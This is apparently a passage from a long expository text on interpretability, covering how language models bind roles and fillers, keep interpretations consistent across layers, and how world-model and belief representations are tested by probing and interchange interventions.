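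*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses the weaker condition that no role is a weighted sum of the others. The agent role then has an unbinding vector u, whose dot product is one with the agent role and zero with every other role. Here u is (1, −0.204), and multiplying the matrix by it gives exactly (0.6, 0.8). The error of 0.2 therefore came from multiplying the matrix by the agent role itself instead of by u.

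Unbinding vectors that give exact recovery can also amplify noise in the matrix. For two roles with overlap c, the unbinding vector has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is the most it can amplify the noise. This factor is only 1.02 for an overlap of 0.2, but about 7 for an overlap of 0.99.

Attention in a transformer resembles reading out a filler with the role vector itself. Each position has a "key" and a "value". Other positions compare their own "query" with the key by a dot product and copy the value in proportion to the match. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets keys as roles and values as fillers, and notes that the analogy works best when the keys are nearly perpendicular, because when keys overlap, a query also retrieves the wrong values.

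### Keeping the vector small

Tensor products grow quickly. Binding a filler of 1,000 numbers to a role of 1,000 numbers gives a million numbers, and putting one clause inside another multiplies that by another 1,000. Vector symbolic architectures, a family of schemes, mostly avoid this growth by keeping every result the same size as its parts.

The best known is Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, which bind a role a to a filler b by circular convolution:

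cₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ b₍ₖ₋ⱼ₎,

where the positions wrap around, so that the one before the first is the last. This takes the same table of products as the tensor product and adds up its entries along wrapped diagonals, so n² numbers become n. The compression loses information, and unbinding returns the filler plus noise. A clean-up memory, which is a list of all known fillers, then replaces the result with the closest match, much as resetting returned a weekday vector to the nearest valid point.

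The noise limits how many pairs fit into one vector. With random vectors of 1,000 numbers and three pairs in the sum, the recovered vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the right filler, while its similarity with a wrong one is typically about 0.03 above or below zero. With 50 pairs, the similarity with the right filler falls to about 0.14. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the most similar wrong word will have about the same similarity, so clean-up often picks a wrong word.

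Ross Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme uses vectors of 1s and −1s, and binds a role to a filler by multiplying their entries position by position. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use vectors of bits, and bind by recording whether the role and filler differ at each position. In both schemes, binding the result with the same role again recovers the filler exactly if the vector holds only one pair, but with noise if it holds several.

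| Scheme | Size of the result | Capacity | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | Filler size × role size, with a further factor for each level of nesting | One exact filler per independent role | Unnecessary if the roles are independent and there is no noise |
| Circular convolution | Same as one part | Roughly proportional to vector size | Needed even for one pair of random vectors |
| Multiply-add-permute | Same as one part | Roughly proportional to vector size | Needed for several pairs |
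| Binary spatter codes | Same as one part | Roughly proportional to vector size | Needed for several pairs |

McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. An experiment that finds tensor product structure in a model therefore doesn't reveal which scheme the model uses.

### Do the parts have to be there?

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that the parts of a representation must be present whenever the whole is and must have effects of their own, so being able to recover them is not enough. They started from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think that the dog bites the man can also think that the man bites the dog. They explained this by saying that both thoughts contain the same symbols in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond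 to those symbols and their arrangement.

A written sentence meets this demand, because the word "dog" is on the page. The matrix with overlapping roles does not obviously meet it, because its rows are (0.8, 0.98) and (0.8, 0), and no row or column is the vector for "dog". Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made this objection to Smolensky in 1990, arguing that parts which are not actually there cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain why thought is systematic.

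Tim van Gelder replied in *Compositionality* (1990) that a whole can have parts in a functional sense, if general and reliable procedures can build it from those parts and recover them from it. For example, let "dog" be 1, "bites" 2 and "man" 3, and encode a three-word sentence as 2 to the power of its first word, times 3 to the power of its second, times 5 to the power of its third. "Dog bites man" is then 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "man bites dog" is 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. No digit of 2,250 stands for "dog", but factorising the number recovers the words in order.

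A system may not need to recover the parts of a combined vector before using them. In 1990 David Chalmers trained a network to turn the vector for a whole active sentence into the vector for its passive version, without first extracting the words. Smolensky likewise held that operations on the whole vector can be sensitive to its structure.

Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, require binding to leave the parts intact, so that the same neurons represent "lion" whether the lion is the larger animal or the smaller one. One way to do this is to have the neurons for "lion" fire in step with those for "larger", and the neurons for "monkey" fire in step with those for "smaller". Hummel and Heaton also think binding is not sufficient for symbolic thought. A cat can apply "can walk on" to a surface it has never seen, but a relation such as "fits inside" requires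 combining two bindings into one structure.

The two sides would look for different evidence. Van Gelder and Smolensky would accept a procedure that recovers parts from new combinations, together with operations on the whole that give the right results. Fodor and Pylyshyn would look for the same "dog" state in every thought about dogs, and for evidence that changing that state changes behaviour. They would also want systematicity to follow from the system's design rather than depend on what a network happens to learn.

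### Binding vectors in language models

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lived in. They proposed that the model adds matching labels, called binding IDs, to the states for "Alice" and "France", and a different matching pair to the states for "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches his. Adding labels fails when all the vectors are summed into one, but it can work here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each occurrence of a token.

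They estimated the difference between the labels by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the labels of the two countries. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In LLaMA-30b, accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect, and swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference. Labels taken from a task about coloured shapes partly worked on a version with three people, giving 71 percent accuracy where chance was 33 percent. These results are strong evidence that the labels carry the binding, at least in short lists.

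In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a subspace that encodes the order in which a text mentions items, and showed that the subspace affects binding. This suggested that models look up an item by its place in that order.

### Longer lists

Looking items up by place turns out to explain little in the middle of a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. One of their examples is a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about Tim. They ran the model on a second list, in which Ann came second and loved pie, with a question about Ann. They then copied the state at the final token from the second run into the first. The answer reveals what the copied state contained:

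- "Jam" means that it contained a position, because Joe's jam is second in the original list.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name "Ann", because Ann loves ale in the original list.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself.

All three mechanisms occurred. With 20 groups in the list, position determined the answer for groups near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 percent of behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model had recorded the position only roughly. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the answer probabilities of the model Gemma 2 2B with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming that all answers were equally likely.

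The pointer is necessary because these models read from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the state for "Tim" cannot contain "tea", so a model asked who loves tea cannot find Tim by searching for a state that contains both. Filler text made the models rely less on names and blurred the positions further. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the models almost lost the positions of groups in the first half of the list, except for the very first group.

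In these experiments, the facts in each list stay fixed. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines how models update a binding when objects change boxes, but its tests cover only a single swap.

### Bindings that a model fails to use

A model can answer wrongly even when its state contains the right binding. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models lists of eight names paired with tasks, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name. They trained a linear probe to read the right task from the model's state. On questions the models got wrong, the probe was right about 32 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the eight tasks. When they changed only the name in the question, the probe's answer tended to change with it, so the probe was not just detecting which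 tasks were in the list.

In a separate test with six pairs, they pushed the state towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points, though the push also made some correct answers wrong. Van Gelder's view treats a binding that a probe can recover as already a good sign, but on Fodor and Pylyshyn's view the binding must also affect the answer to function as a part.

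A probe can also succeed without finding a general role. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied word order and grammar so that neither revealed the agent. Linear probes on the full state at the end of the sentence identified the role with 97.5 to 98.9 percent accuracy in three models. Accuracy was only about 58 percent, where chance was 50, when they used just the small part of the state that researchers can translate into words. A list of the concepts active in that part would therefore include a doctor, a nurse and treatment, but reveal little about who treated whom.

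Probes trained on two pairs of nouns did badly on a third pair, scoring 28 percent at the end of the sentence and 59 to 64 percent at the noun itself. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the 28 percent, which is below chance, to the probing set-up. With only two training pairs, a probe can easily learn the particular nouns instead of the role, so these scores are weak evidence against a general representation of role.

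### Editing one part of a whole

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested for general roles more directly. They fitted tensor products to the states of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They chose the roles, such as "adjective of the object", and fitted the vectors. When they replaced the model's states for the input with the fitted ones at every layer, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points with the best choice of roles.

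They also edited single parts. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the contribution of "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject. The model then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective like this worked 98 percent of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90 percent. A table of unrelated vectors could not handle combinations of filler and role left out of the fitting, but the fitted vectors did much better than chance on them in every task except arithmetic.

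Zhang and McCoy add evidence that a word contributes the same component in different roles. They used a single set of filler vectors to build probes for the subject and the object of a sentence, and these probes largely matched the accuracy of probes trained separately for each role. This comes close to meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that a word contribute the same part to every whole containing it, although here the part is spread over the entire vector.

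The match with symbols is only approximate. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from the state at the final full stop. For complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71 percent exactly from the real states and 96 percent from the tensor products fitted to them. They conclude that the model has a noisy version of a symbolic structure. The roles that fitted these states best were positions in the word order rather than grammatical roles, so the structure in a model's states may differ from the one a linguist would expect.

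### Design or training data

Whether a network learns to bind depends heavily on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They used arbitrary tokens and new pairings each time, then tested whether swapping the binding IDs swapped the answers. It did in every case when tokens could serve as either entities or attributes, and in 44 percent of cases when each token had kept one role throughout training. A vocabulary of only five tokens reduced this to 23 percent. The network's design mattered much less, since a simple network without attention also reached 100 percent.

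Fodor and Pylyshyn could take this as support, because a design that allows both outcomes does not explain why human thought is reliably systematic. Their opponents could answer that varied experience explains this reliability. Even structured vectors don't guarantee systematic behaviour. Conklin (2025) notes in *Information Structure in Mappings* that networks often do much worse when familiar words appear in new contexts. McCoy and colleagues describe networks that were trained with "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made mistakes when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop structured vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

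## Keeping the interpretation consistent across layers and prompts

The commutation condition applies to one operation at a time, but a transformer passes each vector through dozens of layers before it predicts a word. Suppose the vector for "bank" decodes to the edge of a pond after layer 5 and to a place that lends money after layer 6. Unless something in layer 6 accounts for the change, at least one of the decodings is wrong. An interpretation has to hold through the whole run and give matching results for different texts that describe the same situation.

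### A decoding map for every layer

Layers need not share a code. The vectors after layer 5 might place the days of the week on a circle in one plane, and the vectors after layer 6 might place them on a circle in another. Each layer can therefore have its own decoding map, as long as consecutive maps fit the layer between them:

decodeₗ₊₁(Fₗ(v)) = Tₗ(decodeₗ(v)).

Here Fₗ is what the layer does to the vectors, and Tₗ is the matching change in meaning. Because of attention, v stands for the vectors at all positions up to the current one. If every layer satisfies the equation, applying all the layers and then decoding gives the same result as decoding at the start and then making all the changes in meaning.

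The decoding maps again have to be too simple to do the computation themselves. Otherwise, if no layer turns two different inputs into the same output, a decoding map could trace any vector back to the embedding table and return the original token. Every equation would then hold with each Tₗ making no change, whatever the model computed.

### Values and properties in parallel

The framework of Giunti and Garavaglia, which assigns a property to every coordinate, includes a detailed account of how an interpretation carries over from one step to the next. The simplest step is a linear map, in which a matrix M turns an input x into an output y by the value rule

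yⱼ = x₁m₁ⱼ + x₂m₂ⱼ + …

A property rule runs alongside it:

Rⱼ = (P₁ ⊙ P₁ⱼ) ⊕ (P₂ ⊙ P₂ⱼ) ⊕ …

Pᵢ is the property at input coordinate i, Pᵢⱼ is the property assigned to the matrix entry mᵢⱼ, and Rⱼ is the property at output coordinate j. The operation ⊙ replaces the input's property with the matrix entry's. Giunti and Garavaglia read this as an implication from Pᵢ to Pᵢⱼ with strength mᵢⱼ. The operation ⊕ combines the results. Combining a property with itself changes nothing, and combining two different properties gives a third. A matrix entry can also carry a marker that keeps the input's property, or it can be blank and contribute neither a number nor a property.

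For example, let the vector (2, 1) refer to a dog, where the first coordinate represents the property "barks" and the second represents "has fur". A two-by-two matrix then works as follows.

| Input | Contribution to output 1 | Contribution to output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Barks: 2 | "Is an animal", strength 1 | "Is noisy", strength 3 |
| Has fur: 1 | "Is an animal", strength 2 | Blank |
| **Result** | "Is an animal": 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 | "Is noisy": 2 × 3 = 6 |

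The output (4, 6) has to refer to the same dog as the input. If "has fur" had implied "is warm" instead of "is an animal", output 1 would stand for a combination of being an animal and being warm. Trained matrices have a number in every entry, so an output coordinate in a model like Llama could combine thousands of properties.

A transformer applies the same matrix at every position in the text. Giunti and Garavaglia therefore require interpretive uniformity, meaning that at a given stage a coordinate stands for the same property at every position. If the first coordinate stands for "barks" in the vector for "dog", it also stands for "barks" in the vector for "pond", where its value may be close to zero.

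### Attention, addition and normalisation

Attention adds up weighted value vectors from several positions, so it depends heavily on each coordinate having the same meaning at every position. Suppose that "it" attends to "dog" with weight 0.7 and to "pond" with weight 0.3, and that one coordinate of the value vectors stands for "is an animal". If the value is 4 for "dog" and 0 for "pond", the output is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8. Both terms measure the same property, so the output coordinate also stands for "is an animal", but it now describes "it", the position whose query determined the weights. If the coordinate stood for "is an animal" at "dog" and "is wet" at "pond", the output would measure neither property.

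Moving a value from one referent to another works for a pronoun, but it can go wrong for other words. If "bank" attends to "pond" and the coordinate stands for "contains water", the result represents the bank as containing water. The value vectors therefore need to stand for properties that can be true of the receiving position, such as "appears near something that contains water".

After each attention or feed-forward module, the transformer adds the module's output to the vector that went in. Giunti and Garavaglia hold that the sum takes on the properties of the module's output, although addition treats the two vectors alike. This is hard to accept when the properties differ. Suppose the dog's vector is (4, 6), where the first coordinate measures being an animal, and the module adds (0.1, 0), where the first coordinate measures being near water. The sum is (4.1, 6), so the dog's value for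 being near water rises from 0.1 to 4.1 only because it is an animal. The rule gives a sensible result if both vectors have the same property at each coordinate, which the framework allows but does not require. The module can also avoid the problem by writing in a different direction from the existing content. For example, adding (4, 0) and (0, 3) gives (4, 3), from which later layers can read both values.

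Normalisation changes the numbers, but in the framework it has to preserve the referent and the properties. Layer normalisation, before its learned factors, turns (4, 6) into (−1, 1), because the average is 5 and each number is 1 away from it. It also turns (4, 100) into (−1, 1). With two coordinates, it preserves only which number is larger. With thousands, it preserves much more, but it still removes the vector's overall size and any amount common to all coordinates, so these can't carry differences in meaning that later layers need. The dog's value for "is an animal" also changes from 4 to −1. The label can stay the same only if the number now measures the property relative to the dog's other properties, and the next decoding map has to allow for that.

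### How much the labels establish

In two companion papers, Giunti and Garavaglia qualify the assumption that every coordinate stands for a property. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) says that people need not be able to interpret the properties, and *The Transformer Paradigm* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) allows the same coordinate to stand for different properties at successive stages. These concessions make the assumption more realistic but also nearly impossible to refute. Even if a model stores its concepts along directions that don't line up with individual coordinates, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests it may, each coordinate could still be said to have some property that nobody can name.

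The numbers hardly restrict the choice of properties either. We could replace "is an animal" in the example with "is a mineral" at every step, as in Putnam's permutations, and the model would still satisfy both rules.

Giunti and Garavaglia claim only that the formal interpretation shows what an account of grounding would have to explain, and they do not offer such an account. The interpretation does show this, since the account would have to justify a referent for every vector and a property for every coordinate and matrix entry. But a model's fit with the framework is no evidence that its vectors represent anything.

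The requirement that input and output refer to the same object is more restrictive. In their analysis of attention, the object is the token, and a vector can refer to the same token throughout a run because it stays at the same position. If the object is instead the word's meaning, the requirement conflicts with experiments on word pieces and on the last layers.

### Word pieces become words

When a tokenizer splits a word, no single row of the embedding table holds its meaning. Researchers use the term "detokenization" for the process that reassembles the word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 study, which found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer had split it into "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the representation of the whole word emerges in the state at its last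 token.

To find out which parts of a model do this, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and split them artificially, for example "table" into "ta" and "ble". Near the end of the model, they compared the state at the last piece with the state for the intact word. The similarity between the two predicted whether the model would continue as it did after the intact word. Its most probable next token was the same for 78 percent of the splits in the fifth with the highest similarity, and for 24 percent in the lowest fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" worked well, and the model continued with words such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it continued with "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

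Busigin and Pinter located the mechanism using pairs of words that share a piece. The state for "po" plus "or" has a similarity of 0.91 to the state for "poor", but the state for "err" plus "or" has a similarity of only 0.48 to the one for "error". They copied the attention output of the model's second layer from successful runs into failed ones. In pairs that shared the last piece, this closed 53 percent of the gap between the failed run's final state and the state for the successful word. In pairs that shared the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", it closed only 1 percent, but copying the output of the feed-forward network in the same layer closed 53 percent. They concluded that attention brings in a signal from the earlier piece and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

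In twelve models, the merging happened within the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. The method needs an intact word for comparison, so it doesn't cover words missing from the vocabulary, which are the ones a tokenizer normally splits.

The vector at "or" therefore starts as the entry for a common word piece and comes to stand for "poor". Giunti and Garavaglia could say that it still refers to the token "or" and has gained the property of completing the word "poor". That would let them keep their requirement, but the meaning of "poor" would then be among the vector's properties, and the vector would refer only to a position in the text.

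### The current token gives way to the next

In later layers, the state moves from the current token towards the model's prediction of the next one. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) measured when this happens in Gemma-2-2B, which uses one table of vectors for both input and output tokens. They compared the state at every layer with the vectors in that table and checked whether the current or the next token was among the five closest. Over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the balance shifted from the current token to the next at around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar shifts at different depths.

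The depth also varies from token to token. In a passage containing "musical chord into", the state at "chord" decoded to "into" from layer 18. The state at "musical" decoded to "musical" through layer 20 and then to "instrument", a reasonable but incorrect guess at the next word. In the middle layers, many states decoded to unrelated fragments of computer code. Those states may still have had content, because Lys and colleagues used the same decoding map at every layer, and the middle layers may need a different one.

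Their results are also evidence against the rule that a sum takes on only the new properties. The current token remained readable through many additions, so the old content must have survived. Lys and colleagues suspected that this old content interferes with prediction. When they trained small models that could learn to weaken the old vector before an addition, scores on four benchmarks rose slightly, in one case from 34.7 to 35.5.

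A late state may also contain information about more than the next token. *Future Lens* (2023) developed methods for reading the model's predictions several tokens ahead from a single state. After the shift, the represented domain is the words that may follow rather than the words already in the text, and Tₗ has to include an operation such as "choose a likely continuation".

### Texts that lead to the same state

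"It was Monday, and two days passed" and "It was Sunday, and three days passed" both end on Wednesday. A model whose vectors represent the day should give the same answer for both texts when asked what day comes next. More generally, if two texts leave the world in the same state, any continuation that is true after one is also true after the other.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a test for domains with a fixed list of states and exact rules for moving between them. They showed why it isn't enough to check the next token. Imagine a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into any column that isn't full. A model that picks a column at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. The difference between two positions may show up only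 after many moves, so the test has to compare long continuations. It has two parts:

- **Compression:** if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if they lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are valid after only one of them in that case and not in the other.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. They made three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with some random variation, and random walks.

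| Training routes | Valid next turns | Probe accuracy for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect model would score 1 on both parts. The model trained on shortest paths almost always gave valid directions, but when the researchers replaced 10 percent of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, only 6 percent of its routes remained valid. They also gave puzzles about three people in three seats to eight language models available at the time. GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression. The eight models' compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

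These scores depend on a threshold. A continuation counted as accepted if the model gave each of its tokens a probability above 1 percent, so a small difference in probability across that threshold could count as a failure. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoided the threshold by having an opponent play legal chess moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Each of their 24 chess models made at least one illegal move. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67 percent of games against an opponent playing random legal moves, and in 97 percent against the strongest opponent. The test detects illegal moves but doesn't compare different move sequences that lead to the same position, so a model could pass it and still treat those sequences differently.

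The training method matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the random taxi walks for a transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from a little new data. They repeatedly trained models further on small sets of examples in which the right answer depended only on the state, then checked whether a model gave the same answer for inputs in the same state and different answers for inputs in different states. The second check is necessary because a model that gives one answer to everything passes the first. Models of the board game Othello tended to treat positions alike if they had the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed. A model that predicted planets' orbits well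 did not learn Newton's law when trained further on forces, and its predictions followed different laws for different samples of data.

Ordinary language is harder to test than taxi routes or board games. A formal letter and a text message can report the same facts, but the most probable next words will differ because their styles differ. A fair test would compare which facts a model goes on to assert or deny after each one, rather than the probabilities of particular words.

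### Why the taxi model fails

A model can fail the compression test even if it has the right state when two routes meet. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal states of the taxi model trained on random walks. The model failed the compression test on 94 of 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection with the same destination, but in all 146 pairs, both states decoded to the correct intersection. The model also had a largely accurate record of the streets. For intersections left out of the probes' training, linear probes identified where each legal move leads in 89 percent of cases.

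The failures came later in the ride. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the states where the routes met were still decoded correctly in 99.8 percent of cases. Training rides started 9 moves from their destination, while half the rides in one of the original evaluations started at least 32 moves away. Late in these long rides, the signal for the current intersection became weak.

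A weak signal causes errors because the model packs its 4,516 intersection vectors closely together, with 90 percent of their variation in 244 of 1,600 dimensions. Noise can then make the wrong intersection's vector the most active. Many of these errors do no immediate harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. A move that is legal at the wrong intersection is then usually legal at the right one, and the model can recover its position from earlier states. This arrangement resembles the grouping of Othello positions by legal moves, but the taxi model also has separate, readable vectors for individual intersections.

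Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the model is unreliable, but a bad map was not the cause. Decoding at the meeting point covers only one moment of a run, and the compression test covers all of it. Interpreting the taxi model's vectors as places on a map is well supported for rides like those in its training data, but the interpretation fails late in longer rides.

### Four standards for belief

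Consistency across prompts is also central to whether a language model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They propose four standards for such a state, each a matter of degree.

**Accuracy** means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer, which would help explain the model's success. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that met this standard on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their statements contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes must have picked up something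 that coincided with truth in the original statements. Removing all such coincidences is difficult because researchers can use only statements whose truth is settled, and those are also the statements that most people accept and that anyone can check online.

**Coherence** requires the beliefs to fit together. A model that accepts a sentence should reject its negation, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". This same-state test for a pair of sentences works even when nobody knows the answer. For example, a model that accepts that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should reject that it is odd. But a state can be coherent without tracking truth. A state that recorded what is true in a particular novel could pass every logical check, even though much of the novel is false. Collin Burns and colleagues built a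 method mainly on coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein found that it also failed when sentences were rephrased with negations.

**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work for every subject, from cities to arithmetic. (Giunti and Garavaglia's interpretive uniformity concerns positions in a text, not subjects.) Without it, nobody could use a decoder on questions whose answers they don't already know. But uniformity isn't sufficient for representing meaning, since a state that recorded sentence length could be just as uniform. There is some evidence that models fall short of this standard. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was different for negated statements about cities.

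**Use** requires the model to rely on the state in the way appropriate to a belief when it produces text. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether performance gets worse. The result is hard to interpret without knowing what the model is doing, since true beliefs would help it deceive as well as inform. Many states unrelated to truth also affect the output, such as one that records which language to write in.

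The standards work better together, because each excludes candidates that meet the others. The record of a novel fails on accuracy, and the record of sentence length fails on both accuracy and coherence. The standards also apply to token vectors with little change. A decoder for weekdays should usually be right, should give Tuesday for both "the day after Monday" and "the day before Wednesday", and should work in diaries as well as train timetables. The model should also use the information that the decoder extracts.

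Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over a conversation, and they are flexible about where in the model those beliefs are. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences worked better at later layers, perhaps because a model has to evaluate "A" and "B" before it can evaluate "A and B". A method could look in different layers for different sentences and still be uniform, as long as it had a general rule for where to look. It could also use a separate decoding map for each layer, as long as the rule for choosing the map was the same for every prompt. Otherwise, a researcher could pick whichever map gives the expected answer.

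## Testing the mapping by changing a model's vectors

If the vector at "Monday" represents the day a model counts from, replacing it with Friday's vector should make the model count from Friday. Chalmers's reply to the rock argument depended on conditionals like this one, about what a system would do in a different state. Nobody can return a rock to an earlier state to test such a conditional, but a language model's states are numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers can pause a run, overwrite part of a vector and let the run continue.

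### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the theory behind these tests and present it as a more precise version of Chalmers's approach. The theory treats the supposed algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. For counting days, the variables are the starting day D, the number of days K and the answer A, and the rule is A = D + K, with seven subtracted if the sum passes six. The test has five steps:

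1. Write the supposed algorithm as a causal model.
2. Align each variable with a part of the model's vectors, such as one plane at one layer and token.
3. Run the model on a "source" prompt and record the part aligned with the variable under test.
4. Run the model on a "base" prompt, overwrite the same part with the recorded numbers, and let the run continue.
5. Set the variable to its source value in the algorithm, and compare the algorithm's answer with the model's.

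Steps 3 and 4 make up an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change,

decode(network's run after the change) = algorithm's run after the matching change.

This extends the commutation condition to runs that someone has altered. The alignment in step 2 matters because agreement under interventions does not by itself locate each variable in the network, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

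Suppose the base prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the source prompt is "Three days from Friday is". Suppose also that the state at the day's token has three numbers. The first two give the day's position on a circle of seven days, and the third gives the number of days to count. The base state is (1, 0, 2) and the source state is (−0.90, −0.43, 3). Copying the first two numbers from source to base gives (−0.90, −0.43, 2). If the next layer rotates the position by two sevenths of a full turn, the result is (0.62, −0.78), and the model outputs "Sunday". The algorithm gives the same answer, because Sunday is two days after Friday.

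Other answers would count against the alignment. The original answer, "Wednesday", would mean the copied numbers made no difference. The source prompt's answer, "Monday", would suggest they contained the finished result instead of the starting day.

Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. With seven days and seven durations there are 49 prompts, and 49 × 48 = 2,352 ordered pairs of different prompts. In 294 pairs both prompts start from the same day, so the swap should change nothing, and swapping a part that the model ignores would still give an IIA of 12.5 percent. In another 294 pairs the durations are equal, so the predicted answer is also the source prompt's answer. The predicted answer differs from both prompts' answers only in the remaining 1,764 pairs.

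### Finding the part to swap

Sometimes a variable occupies its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that takes four bits and computes whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so together they hold the variable "the first pair is equal". Neither is enough alone, since each is also zero for one of the two unequal pairs.

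In language models, a variable is more often spread over many coordinates. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Geiger developed with other colleagues, looks for a rotation that gathers it into a few. As *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the method, a swap rotates both states, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotates back. With R for the rotation and k for the number of coordinates copied,

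new state = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of R·source, remaining coordinates of R·base).

For example, let the base state be (3, 1) and the source state (1, 5), and suppose the variable is the sum of the two coordinates. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the sum on one axis and the difference on the other, each scaled by a constant. The base has sum 4 and difference 2, and the source has sum 6. Replacing the base's sum with the source's gives a state with sum 6 and difference 2, which is (4, 2). Copying either original coordinate from the source would also have changed the difference.

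The search starts with an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's answers after swaps match the algorithm's, while the model's weights stay fixed. The tester then measures IIA on pairs that the search did not use. The paper on pronouns takes a high score to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis. That interpretation is too strong, because the search trains the rotation to produce the kind of answers that the test counts.

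### Calculating with days and months

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles of days and months to calculate. Their prompts had the form "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

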